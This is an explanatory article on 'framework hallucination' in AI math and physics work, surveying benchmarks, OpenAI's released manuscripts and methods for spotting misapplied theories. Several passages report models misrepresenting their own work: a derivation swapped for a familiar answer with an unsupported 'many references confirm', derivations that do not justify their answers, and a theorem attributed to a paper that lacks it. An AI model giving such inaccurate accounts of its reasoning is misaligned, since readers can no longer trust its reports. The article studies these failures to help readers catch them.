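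Models have improved since then, and the top score on Surge AI's current Riemann-bench leaderboard is 74.4%. If the problems are unchanged, the best model now fails in about a quarter of its runs, compared with 94% for the best models in the paper. *Where Deduction Breaks Down* attributes framework hallucination and fabricated theorems to "fundamental limitations" in how current models reason deductively. That is hard to reconcile with such fast improvement, at least on problems of this kind, although the remaining failures may include the same errors.

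Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and the Riemann-Bench paper invites developers to submit models through a controlled evaluation service. Evidence that models fail on problems written by experts helps to sell both the data and the evaluations. Keeping the problems private prevents models from learning the answers in training, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the problems.

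### From a wrong answer to a wrong theory

A model's final-answer score sets an upper limit on how often framework hallucinations lead it to a wrong answer. If the model's answer is wrong in 94% of its runs, the limit is 94%. At a score of 74.4%, the limit is 25.6%. The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, because runs also fail through calculation slips, false lemmas and unfinished attempts. Garre and colleagues don't count the runs in which a model substituted an unsuitable framework.

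The ceiling doesn't include runs in which an unsuitable theory happens to give the right answer. This is unlikely when the answer is 1205, or $-13/72$ as in the topological recursion sample. It is much more likely for Hairer's yes-or-no question about the $\Phi^4$ measure, where scoring only the answer would give full marks to some bad arguments.

### Error counts in university-level proofs

Counts of errors in written proofs are more informative, because a grader has to examine the argument. The benchmark that separates assumption errors from strategy-level errors has 245 university-level proof problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams. The best model tested, GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, solved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the exam problems, failing on 94 in total. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, failed on 177. An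 automatic verifier trained on experts' annotations decided which proofs failed, so any mistakes it made affect these counts.

| Error in the failed proof | GPT-5.5 (94 failures) | Intern-S2 (177 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged whether the statement is true | 27 (28.7%) | 36 (20.3%) |
| Misread the problem | 14 (14.9%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Theorem misapplication | 2 (2.1%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 (10.6%) | 16 (9.0%) |
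| Unjustified logical leap | 13 (13.8%) | 41 (23.2%) |
| Circular reasoning, false claim or miscalculation | 13 (13.8%) | 40 (22.6%) |
| Incomplete argument or wrong internal reference | 2 (2.1%) | 18 (10.2%) |
| Other | 13 (13.8%) | 13 (7.3%) |

Theorem misapplication, here meaning the use of a theorem while violating its conditions or without checking them, accounts for only three failures across both models, under 1% of each model's 245 attempts. We can't conclude from these categories that framework hallucination is also rare.

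Each failed proof counts towards one category only, and a proof that relies on an unsuitable theory could end up in several of them. One example of an "unjustified assumption" is a proof that takes a subspace to be finite-dimensional when the problem doesn't say so. This can matter a great deal. In a finite-dimensional space, a linear map from the space to itself that never sends two vectors to the same place must also reach every vector. In a space of infinite sequences, the map

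$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)\mapsto(0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

never sends two sequences to the same place, yet it reaches no sequence that starts with 1. A proof that used finite-dimensional theory throughout such a space would be a framework hallucination, but a grader could reasonably record it as an unjustified assumption.

Another example shows that one mistake can fit many labels. A model attempted a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It used the calculus of variations to show that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. It then concluded that the circle is the shortest without proving that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer. If $N$ is the largest, then $N^2$ can't exceed $N$, so $N$ must be 1.

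An expert marked this step as fatal, although the conclusion about circles is true. A grader could call the error theorem misapplication because the model treated a necessary condition as sufficient, an unjustified assumption because the model assumed existence without proving it, or a logical leap. The calculus of variations suits the problem and the proof needs only an existence theorem, so the error isn't really a framework hallucination.

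"Strategy-level errors", which make up 43.6% of GPT-5.5's failures, combine the first two rows of the table. In 27 of these 41 proofs, the model misjudged whether the statement was true, for example by looking for a counterexample to a true proposition. In the other 14, it misread the problem. Despite the category's name, the percentage therefore doesn't show that the model often chooses the wrong theory.

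The test conditions probably discourage the error as well. The prompt allows only well-known theorems, roughly those famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and warns that using more obscure results will earn a zero. It also asks the model to say when it is unsure of a step. The theory taught in a course usually fits the course's problems. None of this is true of research questions, so even an accurate error rate from these proofs might not apply to them.

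To measure framework hallucination directly, graders would have to check whether each response's argument as a whole depends on a theory whose conditions the problem doesn't meet, even when the conclusion is correct. An expert panel could do this for 94 failed proofs in a reasonable time.

### "Hidden assumption" in an older study

In 2025 Guo and colleagues tested ten models on 200 problems, 140 from school mathematics and 60 from undergraduate courses. The models' overall scores ranged from 14% to 59.5%. "Hidden assumption" was one of four error categories that dominated the failures of all ten models, along with logic violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1.

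The error categories differ too much from those in the university-level benchmark for a comparison to show that models have since learned to check their theorems. Guo and colleagues also use "hidden assumption" for conditions that the problem never gave, which are counted separately from theorem misapplication in the later benchmark. Their model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also give one proof several labels, so a proof with three kinds of flaw was counted in three categories.

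They checked the grader, Gemini, against human judgments on a sample of 240 proofs and report high agreement. Where the two disagreed, Gemini tended to be too strict. It sometimes rejected a correct use of an unfamiliar theorem because the model had not proved the theorem. Gemini labeled such proofs incomplete, so these errors shouldn't have inflated the count of hidden assumptions.

Guo and colleagues also tried prompts that asked three of the models to review their own work for logic violations, vague arguments or incomplete proofs. Overall scores changed by between −4.5 and +4.5 percentage points, with no consistent improvement. None of the prompts targeted hidden assumptions, so the experiment does not show whether telling a model to check each theorem's hypotheses would help.

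### What mathematicians report from their own fields

Specialists report less systematically, but they can identify the theory a model misapplied. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a research mathematician describes asking chatbots whether technical conjectures are true. The chatbots' arguments tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong on cutting-edge ones. Every model the mathematician asked wrongly assumed that the theory of idempotents works the same way in a weak infinite-dimensional setting.

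An idempotent is an operation that has no further effect when repeated, such as projecting a point onto a plane. In ordinary algebra this is a single equation, $e\cdot e=e$. In higher category theory, a reversible deformation from $e\cdot e$ to $e$ replaces the equation. There are two ways to reduce $e\cdot e\cdot e$ to $e$, depending on which pair we combine first. A further deformation has to connect these two ways, another has to do the same for four copies, and so on without end. Not every deformation from $e\cdot e$ to $e$ extends to such a system, so an argument that checks only the first deformation can fail.

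This looks like the $\Phi^4$ case, in that a real theory works in the familiar setting and fails in a less familiar one. It also suggests that different models can share a framework hallucination, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a theory applies. But the report concerns one person's informal chats with models of the generation that attempted the 2025 olympiad.

Howlett reports a related problem from the first round of First Proof, where models cited real results as if they were stronger than they are. For example, a model might cite a theorem about compact spaces as though it covered all spaces. If the space in the problem isn't compact, applying the theorem is theorem misapplication, though not necessarily framework hallucination.

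### Reviews of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The manuscripts may contain framework hallucinations, but no mathematician in the press coverage names a theory that the model misapplied.

The best-documented error was a calculation slip rather than a misapplied theory. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the release. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Those two relied on a faulty result from another manuscript, but nothing in the account suggests that their theory was unsuitable.

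OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The problems with hypotheses could be misapplied theorems, or they could be statements that were too general and needed an extra hypothesis, with the same theory and nearly the same proof. Someone would have to compare the old and new versions to find out which kind of correction OpenAI made.

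OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. More errors probably remain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a formal proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors, some of them possibly serious, and worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

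Other comments concern the writing or the difficulty of reviewing so much material. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

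A few harsher verdicts are too vague to count as evidence of framework hallucination. Peter Woit wrote on his blog, in the post before *AI and Chiral Fermions*, that "some of the proofs are just wrong", without saying how. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes GPT-5.6 Sol's description of one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination", but the quotation from Sol, another OpenAI model, doesn't identify an error. The article also reports that a senior mathematician found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. An unintelligible proof might contain a misapplied theory, a different mistake or no mistake.

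The lack of named cases is weak evidence that the new model avoids the error. Most of these comments came within days of the release, and Buzzard warned that the community would need time to accept the results.

OpenAI also chose which results to release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If OpenAI's checks caught a framework hallucination before publication, that argument would be among the unpublished attempts. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A record of those problems that included the failed arguments would be much better than the manuscripts for counting framework hallucinations.

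## What do evaluations and expert reviews in physics show?

The best models now make few errors for researchers to study on one demanding physics benchmark. In October 2026, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* introduced QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Twelve of the 39 models in the study scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75.

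Each problem has a closed-form answer. A computer algebra program compares it with the model's answer, and Claude Opus 5, which is also one of the 39 models, judges any answer the program can't confirm. The program confirmed only 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and Opus 5 accepted the rest. That is a large share to leave to a model grader, but on a sample of 60 responses, Opus 5 agreed with human experts about correctness 98% of the time.

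These scores are good evidence that current models can do long calculations in this field. They are weaker evidence about how models choose a theory, because the problems leave little to choose. The team tried early versions on Claude Sonnet 5 and added assumptions, definitions and conventions where the responses showed they were missing. For example, one problem about free fermions now specifies the sector of the theory, the normalisation and the ordering convention.

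### How the failures divide

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four categories: the conceptual and strong-prior errors defined earlier, calculation errors, and instruction-following errors. The last category includes answers to a different question and responses without a boxed final answer.

The paper reports each category as a share of failures. The last two columns below combine those shares with the models' accuracy scores to estimate how often each error occurs among all answers. The stronger half is assumed to be the best 20 models, which together gave about 75 wrong answers out of 1,500. The other 19 gave about 460 out of 1,425.

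| Error | Share of failures, stronger half | Share of failures, weaker half | Share of all answers, stronger half | Share of all answers, weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | about 1% | about 15% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | about 1% | about 6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% | about 1% | about 4% |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% | about 2% | about 7% |

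The paper describes conceptual errors as uncommon in stronger models. They are uncommon across all of these models' answers, but among the failures they are exactly as common as strong-prior errors. Stronger models also make fewer strong-prior errors per answer, so the table does not show that they rely more on familiar results. The strong-prior share of failures rises from 13.4% to 23.4% because conceptual errors have fallen much faster.

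### The right charge in the wrong units

One strong-prior error shows how far this category can be from framework hallucination. The problem concerns an SU(2) gauge theory, a relative of electromagnetism with three interacting fields in place of one. Its Lagrangian has the usual electromagnetic term and a second term proportional to a constant $\theta$. The task is to find the conserved charge that belongs to a given symmetry, which changes the gauge field by

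$$\delta A_i^a=\frac{1}{ev}D_i\phi^a .$$

Here $e$ is the coupling strength, $\phi$ is a Higgs field and $v$ sets its size. By Noether's theorem, the charge is the field's momentum multiplied by this change and integrated over space. In the problem's conventions the momentum is $E_i^a+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}B_i^a$, where $E$ and $B$ are the electric and magnetic fields. Write $Q$ for $\frac1v\int E_i^aD_i\phi^a$ and $g$ for the same integral with $B$ in place of $E$. Then the charge is

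$$\mathcal Q=\frac{Q}{e}+\frac{\theta e}{8\pi^2}\,g .$$

Kimi-K3 derived this expression, then multiplied it by $e$ so that the first term would be the electric charge in its usual form, and answered $Q+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}g$. But the problem fixes the size of the transformation, which fixes the size of the charge. The factor also matters in physics, because the charge takes only whole-number values in the problem's normalisation. Edward Witten used this fact in 1979 to show that a magnetic monopole's electric charge depends on $\theta$.

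Kimi-K3 used the right theory throughout, and a reader could correct its answer by dividing by $e$. A similar correction would not have fixed the $\Phi^4$ argument.

The paper's example of a conceptual error isn't a framework hallucination either, because GPT-5.6 Luna chose a suitable method but miscounted. It had to work out how badly a Feynman diagram diverges. Each vertex in the diagram has one end of a vector line attached. An internal line has both ends at vertices and an external line has one, so the number of vertices is $2I+E$, where $I$ and $E$ count internal and external vector lines. Luna wrote $I+E$, so its formula makes each extra vertex add 3 to the degree of divergence in four dimensions instead of 1.

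A framework hallucination could still be classed as either a conceptual or a strong-prior error. It could also be classed as an instruction-following error if the response had no boxed answer, because the grader had to check for those errors first. If we ignore that possibility, conceptual and strong-prior errors together give a rough ceiling. In the stronger half, at most about 2% of answers were wrong because of a framework hallucination, and the true figure is probably much lower. This ceiling depends on Opus 5's sorting, which the experts didn't check.

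### Correct answers without a supporting derivation

The study also found that, on average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers had a displayed derivation that didn't justify them. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge of a system of two anticommuting fields, a number that depends on a parameter $\lambda$. Its last line of working contained the expression

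$$\lambda^2+(\lambda-1)^2-2\lambda(\lambda-1)=\big(\lambda-(\lambda-1)\big)^2=1,$$

which would make the central charge 2 for every $\lambda$. The response then gave $-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2$, citing "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". This is the correct formula. At $\lambda=2$, the case that string theorists use, it gives $-26$.

Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3 each replaced their own calculation with a familiar result. This lost Kimi-K3 the mark because its calculation was right, but gained Opus 4.6 a mark because its calculation was wrong and the familiar result was correct. A benchmark that scores only final answers will therefore miss this substitution whenever the familiar result is correct.

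The grader behind the 7.2% figure was instructed to judge whether the final answer follows from the derivation. In a framework hallucination it does, so the figure is not a count of framework hallucinations that reached the right answer. A solver who used dominated convergence on the rectangles of height $n/\ln n$ would pass this test, and so would the derivation in Hsu's paper. The figure is also rough, because Opus 5 agreed with the experts about faithfulness on only 73% of the sample, and the 27% disagreement rate is nearly four times the 7.2% being measured.

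### Questions that require the right description

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, studied questions where more of the work lies in finding the right way to describe a problem. They wrote twelve questions about quantum field theory and string theory, each about a claim that experts often repeat without giving the full argument. Their rubric has five levels:

- Level 0: the final statement is correct.
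- Level 1: the response names the key concept.
- Level 2: it links the concepts in a chain of reasoning.
- Level 3: it supplies the steps that experts usually leave out.
- Level 4: it adds something further, such as an example or the limits of the claim.

Each level is worth one point. All ten model configurations reached level 0 on at least eleven questions, which isn't surprising because most of the questions state the conclusion and ask why it holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached level 3 on eleven questions, GPT-5.2 on seven and Qwen3.5 on six, while the other seven configurations each reached it on one to three.

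GPT-4.1 left out a step when it answered a question about Chern–Simons theory. The theory describes particles in a plane whose spin can be fractional, and it comes in versions labelled by a whole number $k$. The question asks why only even values of $k$ give a bosonic theory, one that makes sense without the extra structure that fermions need. A particle of charge $q$ has spin $q^2/2k$. GPT-4.1 considered a particle of charge $k$, whose spin is $k/2$, and observed that this is a whole number only if $k$ is even.

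But the test GPT-4.1 used applies only to particles that no other particle in the theory can detect by circling them. When a particle of charge $m$ circles one of charge $q$, the state picks up a phase of $e^{2\pi i qm/k}$. For $q=k$ this phase equals 1 for every $m$, so the test does apply to a particle of charge $k$. GPT-4.1's argument uses the right framework but has a gap, because it never checks this condition. One more sentence would have completed it.

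### The word "anomaly"

Yu and colleagues focus mostly on two questions they call "conceptual hinges", where the solver has to reorganise the problem before deriving anything. One concerns six-dimensional field theories, and in the other, the solver has to reconcile two common statements about anomalies.

According to one statement, a symmetry with an anomaly holds in the classical theory but fails in the quantum theory. According to the other, physicists can use a symmetry and its anomaly to connect a quantum theory's behaviour at short and long distances. It is hard to see how a symmetry could be useful in a quantum theory where it doesn't hold.

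The word "anomaly" has two meanings. In a chiral anomaly, quantum effects destroy the symmetry, so the corresponding charge is no longer conserved. With a 't Hooft anomaly, the symmetry is exact, but we can't consistently turn it into a gauge symmetry like the one behind electromagnetism. In four dimensions, the simplest 't Hooft anomaly is the sum of the cubes of the charges of the massless left-handed fermions. This sum must be the same at short and long distances as long as the symmetry remains unbroken.

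A solver who treats a 't Hooft anomaly as a chiral one will misapply a theory, so this question tests for something close to framework hallucination. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is "representation selection". In their view, models have the necessary knowledge but often fail to find the framing the problem needs.

### How much can twelve questions support?

The averages across the ten configurations only partly support this conclusion. Yu and colleagues sort the questions by whether the answer follows from a direct derivation or a consistency requirement, and by whether the solver can stay within one description.

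| Type of question | Number of questions | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct derivation, one description | 4 | 3.4 |
| Direct derivation, several descriptions | 3 | 3.0 |
| Consistency requirement, one description | 3 | 3.0 |
| Consistency requirement, several descriptions (the hinges) | 2 | 2.2 |

The two middle rows have exactly the same average, so any special difficulty is limited to the two hinge questions. This weakens the paper's claim that models consistently do better on questions with a direct derivation.

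Even there, the whole drop comes from four models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Nemotron 3 Super, which average less than 1 point on the hinge questions. The other six configurations average 3.1, the same as on the other consistency questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the theory poorly. It reached level 3 on only one of the twelve questions, and its scores imply that this was the hinge question about six-dimensional theories.

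Yu and colleagues got more direct evidence by adding a hint to the anomaly question, telling the model to consider whether "anomaly" had the same sense in both statements. Seven of the ten scores rose, two stayed the same, and GPT-4.1's fell from 3 to 1. Qwen3.5's rose from 0 to 4, which fits the idea that it had the physics knowledge and only needed a pointer to the right distinction.

The other six improvements were one point each, and none of those models reached level 3. (The paper lists one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as reaching it, but its total of 3 points corresponds to level 2.) So most of the models had difficulties beyond finding the right framing. The hint also reveals much of the answer, since the question tests the distinction between the two meanings. A second hint, an explicit instruction to distinguish different notions of anomaly, raised Qwen3.5 only to 2. With one score for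 each model and prompt, we can't tell how much of this is chance.

Twelve questions are enough to show that a model can state a correct conclusion without being able to reconstruct the argument for it. The claim of a general weakness in choosing representations depends on only two questions, which is too few to establish it. The rubric records which steps are missing but not what the model used in their place, so a response that applied the wrong theory could get the same score as one that said almost nothing.

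### A phase transition with no symmetry to break

Condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together, provides clearer examples. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 problems from an international panel of researchers in the field. GPT-5 solved 30%, the most of the 17 models tested, and the average was 11.4%. GPT-5 solves 92% of QFT-Bench. These 2025 scores are for models now at least a year old, so they don't describe current systems.

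The panel also wrote its problems to make models fail. Contributors could try a draft on four models, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini, and revise it until all four failed. This makes the scores a poor guide to how models perform in ordinary research. But writing problems this way teaches contributors what kinds of problems models get wrong, and some of their examples involve a theory that does not apply.

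The best one is the mixed-field Ising model. It describes a magnet whose spins point up or down, in the presence of a sideways field and a vertical field. The simplest approximation gives the energy as

$$f(m)=am^2+bm^4-hm ,$$

where $m$ is the magnetisation, $h$ is the vertical field, $b$ is positive, and $a$ increases with the sideways field. Suppose first that $h=0$. Then flipping every spin, which changes $m$ to $-m$, leaves the energy the same. If $a$ is positive, the energy is lowest at $m=0$. If $a$ is negative, there are two equally low points, at $m=\pm\sqrt{-a/2b}$, and the magnet has to settle into one of them. This is a symmetry-breaking phase transition, and it happens at $a=0$.

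A vertical field removes the symmetry. If $h$ is positive, the lowest point is always at a positive value of $m$ and moves smoothly as $a$ changes, so there is no symmetry-breaking transition. According to Pan and colleagues, some models still predicted one as the sideways field varied.

This fits the definition of framework hallucination well. The theory of symmetry-breaking transitions is real, but it applies only when there is a symmetry to break, and here there plainly isn't one. Pan and colleagues describe the case in a single sentence, without naming the models or saying how many made the mistake. We also can't check how much of the reasoning relied on the false premise, because we don't have the responses.

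### Extra symmetries and other familiar assumptions

In another problem, the solver must count the separate blocks that a set of symmetries creates among the quantum states of electrons on a 3-by-3 lattice, using only the listed symmetries. Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless assumed that the number of electrons is conserved. This is true in most textbook models, but theories of superconductivity often include terms that create or remove electrons in pairs, which connect states with different numbers of electrons. Sorting the states by electron number would then separate states that belong in the same block.

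Pan and colleagues think that when a problem looks hard, models tend to change its assumptions to match a more standard one. That would make this case silent problem reformulation rather than framework hallucination. The two are hard to distinguish here, because a model that assumes a conservation law has both altered the problem and adopted a theory that doesn't fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro at least stated its assumption, which makes the error easy to find.

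Models can also give a familiar explanation instead of the right one. Quantum Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by adding up random samples. In some systems, positive and negative samples nearly cancel, which makes the calculation extremely slow. Physicists call this the sign problem. When asked what limits the efficiency of one quantum Monte Carlo calculation, models often blamed the sign problem even though the calculation didn't have one. When the prompt specified that there was no sign problem, some models found the real bottleneck. Qwen3.5 similarly did better on the anomaly question once someone had ruled out the wrong idea.

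The panel's case studies of typical failures also include a problem about the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's response to a small push to its spontaneous fluctuations. The theorem normally fails for self-propelled particles, since they use up energy and their motion looks different when run backwards. The particle in the problem moves at a constant speed $v_0$ in a direction $u$, so it looks like such a case, but it also turns in response to the surrounding potential $V$.

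Suppose the probability $P$ of finding the particle at a point is proportional to $e^{-V/T}$, the Boltzmann distribution for a constant $T$. The particle's forward motion changes $P$ at the rate $\frac{v_0}{T}(u\cdot\nabla V)P$, and its turning changes $P$ at the opposite rate. $P$ therefore stays constant over time, and it keeps the same form if we alter $V$ slightly. This is enough for the theorem to hold, even though the motion is irreversible. A solver who recognises a self-propelled particle and applies the usual theory will get the wrong answer, and can see why only by calculating with the given equations.

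### When the reference answer is doubtful

One of the panel's case studies may not show a model error. The problem is to find the lowest energy per site for electrons on a triangular lattice at half filling, with a strong repulsion $U_0$ between two electrons on one site and $U_1$ between electrons on neighbouring sites. Three Gemini models answered $U_0/3+2U_1$, based on a pattern in which sites hold zero, one and two electrons. The reference answer is $U_1/2$, based on alternating full and empty rows in which no site holds two electrons. Pan and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to weak geometric reasoning and partly to the models' pattern being more common in textbooks.

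But each site can hold two electrons with opposite spins, so half filling normally means one electron per site. If no site holds two, every site holds exactly one, no row is empty, and the energy is $3U_1$. The reference answer is correct for half an electron per site. With one electron per site, the Gemini models' pattern has the lowest energy whenever $U_0$ is less than $3U_1$. Unless the full problem defines the filling in an unusual way, the models' answer seems reasonable for the question as most physicists would read it.

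This matters for counting framework hallucinations, because a grader who trusted the reference answer could easily conclude that the models had applied a familiar textbook pattern to a problem it doesn't fit.

### Research challenges in CritPt

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) set longer tasks in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. More than 50 physicists drew on their own research to write 71 unpublished challenges, each about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. GPT-5 averaged 5.7% on the 70 challenges in the test set, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web.

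GPT-5's successes without tools were concentrated on a few challenges. It attempted each of the 70 challenges five times, so its 5.7% score means about 20 correct runs out of 350, and at least 12 of those came from three challenges. It failed all five attempts at most of the others. As with the mathematics benchmarks, the scores don't show whether it kept making the same mistake.

CritPt is designed so that the wrong theory is unlikely to give the right answer, which would help in a study of framework hallucination. Many quantities in physics take the same simple value in very different systems. For example, materials with different microscopic details can share a topological number such as 1, so a solver could analyse the wrong system with the wrong theory and still get the right answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for quantities that depend on the details of the system, with values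 such as long decimals or complicated formulas.

However, they leave a broad analysis of failure modes to a later paper, so we can't tell from the scores how many failures involved an inapplicable theory. Older evidence suggests that many research-level failures have simpler causes. TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems from February 2025, is now only of historical interest, but Yu and colleagues cite it as evidence that symbolic and logical errors dominate when models attempt open-ended research problems.

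The one challenge that Zhu and colleagues published in full also suggests a simpler cause. The task is to find how reliably a small quantum circuit prepares a certain state when each of its five two-qubit gates may introduce any of 15 errors. Each gate therefore has 16 possible outcomes, including no error, which gives $16^5$, or just over a million, combinations. In some combinations the errors cancel, some trigger a check that discards the run, and the rest spoil the result.

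GPT-5 failed this challenge in all five attempts without tools, succeeded in four when it could run code, and succeeded in only two when it could also search the web. Running code doesn't give a model the right theory of quantum errors, so GPT-5 probably had a suitable theory from the start and made mistakes keeping track of the calculation.

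## How can a reader find the error?

To find a framework hallucination, a reader has to compare the theory with the problem instead of just rereading the derivation:

1. Restate the objects and conditions that the problem fixes.
2. List every theory, named theorem and "standard" fact that the argument uses.
3. Write the hypotheses of each one beside the facts of the problem.
4. Ask where the argument uses the feature that makes the problem hard.
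5. Test the argument on a special or limiting case.
6. Look for an independent route to the answer.

### Comparing the theory with the problem

A reader should restate the problem from its original text, because the response may have changed it. For First Proof, Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution, whose transition probabilities are not described by the polynomials that define that distribution. The best answer in Abouzaid and colleagues' tests used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can produce any distribution by building it into the transition probabilities. Anyone who had written down the restriction could have rejected this answer without checking the algebra.

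The list of theories should include uncited claims and unnamed formulas, since a false premise can easily enter through either. It helps to check the brief parts of the proof first. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps.

A reader can check a theorem's hypotheses in the original source, because a model may cite the theorem as stronger than it is. *First Proof Second Batch* gives an example. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than $\sqrt3$ times as long as it is wide. His theorem requires maps that preserve lengths, as bending paper does. His new question replaced paper with maps that shrink one edge of each triangle and stretch the other two. One AI solution applied the original theorem anyway, an error that a reader could easily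 see by comparing the theorem with the problem. The other three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof to the new maps.

*RMA* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research mathematics, has a useful format for these notes. The system must record each theorem's assumptions, the claims the theorem supports and the limits on where it applies.

### Testing the argument as a whole

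If an argument never uses the feature that makes a problem hard, it would also prove the version without that feature, which may be false. Nikhil Srivastava's question in the first round of First Proof concerns an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality fails for polynomials in general. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt never used the fact that the roots stay real, so Srivastava could tell that its strategy would not work.

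In a similar way, Shmuel Weinberger rejected a family of attempted proofs that a certain kind of manifold doesn't exist. These proofs used only two of a manifold's properties. Spaces with both properties do exist, so no proof of this kind can succeed.

A cited result that would settle the question in one line also deserves suspicion. In the second round, one solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

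A reader can often work out a special case without knowing which theory is right. As a pendulum's starting angle approaches 180 degrees, the pendulum comes close to balancing upright and its period should grow without limit, but the small-angle formula still gives 2.0 s. A referee checked another solution to Guth's problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, by multiplying every side length by $c$. The left sides of two claimed inequalities grew like $c^4$ and the right sides like $c^5$, so neither inequality could hold at every scale.

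When a special case contradicts the conclusion, the reader can check each line of the proof against that case and look for the first one that is false. The reader learns much less when the case agrees with the conclusion, because a flawed argument can still give the right answer there, as the $\Phi^4$ argument does in two dimensions.

An independent check should not rely on the premise in doubt. It could be a numerical simulation, a direct count of small cases or a proof from another theory. Asking the same model again is a weak check because the model can repeat its error. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice mechanics questions, 100 times each. The model chose the same wrong answer all 100 times on two of the questions.

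A second proof in the same response may not be independent of the first. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a response by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, that contained two proofs. The second relied on the first, which had a well-hidden fatal error.

### Which steps need a specialist?

A careful reader with some training in the subject can usually restate the problem and list the theorems, but the restatement can go wrong because specialists leave some conditions unstated. Weinberger's question is about lattices in semisimple Lie groups, and specialists assume that these groups are linear, meaning that we can represent them by matrices. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, this unstated assumption can lead an automated checker to report a flaw that isn't there. A human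 reader from another field could make the same mistake.

Comparing hypotheses is harder. A non-specialist could spot the mismatch in the Möbius band solution, but probably not the one in a solution to a second-round problem about a random equation. That proof needed a result to hold for every starting point and cited it as if it did, but the result holds only for almost every one. According to the editors' summary, this error would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

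Specialists can get stuck too. In one solution to a problem about matroids, referees found that a supposedly known fact wasn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

Usually only a specialist can identify what makes a problem hard or find another proof. A non-specialist can still save the specialist time by isolating the premise in doubt. A specialist can answer "Is the $\Phi^4$ measure equivalent to the free field in three dimensions?" much faster than "Is this proof correct?"

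### Nelson's question

Paul Nelson's question for First Proof comes from representation theory, which studies symmetry groups by how they act on spaces of functions. It involves two groups of invertible matrices, one $n \times n$ and the other $(n+1) \times (n+1)$, with entries in a number system $F$. For example, $F$ could be the 5-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of 5.

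A representation $\Pi$ of the larger group supplies functions $W$, and a representation $\pi$ of the smaller group supplies functions $V$. The Rankin–Selberg integral multiplies a $W$ by a $V$ and adds up the result over the smaller group, with a weight that depends on a complex number $s$. In Nelson's version, we evaluate $W$ at $g\,u_Q$ instead of at the matrix $g$, where $u_Q$ is the identity matrix with one extra entry, $Q$. The size of $Q$ depends on the conductor of $\pi$, which roughly measures how finely the functions $V$ vary.

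Nelson asks whether, given $\Pi$, a single $W$ works for every $\pi$, and the answer is yes. Here $W$ works for $\pi$ if some $V$ makes the twisted integral finite and nonzero for all $s$.

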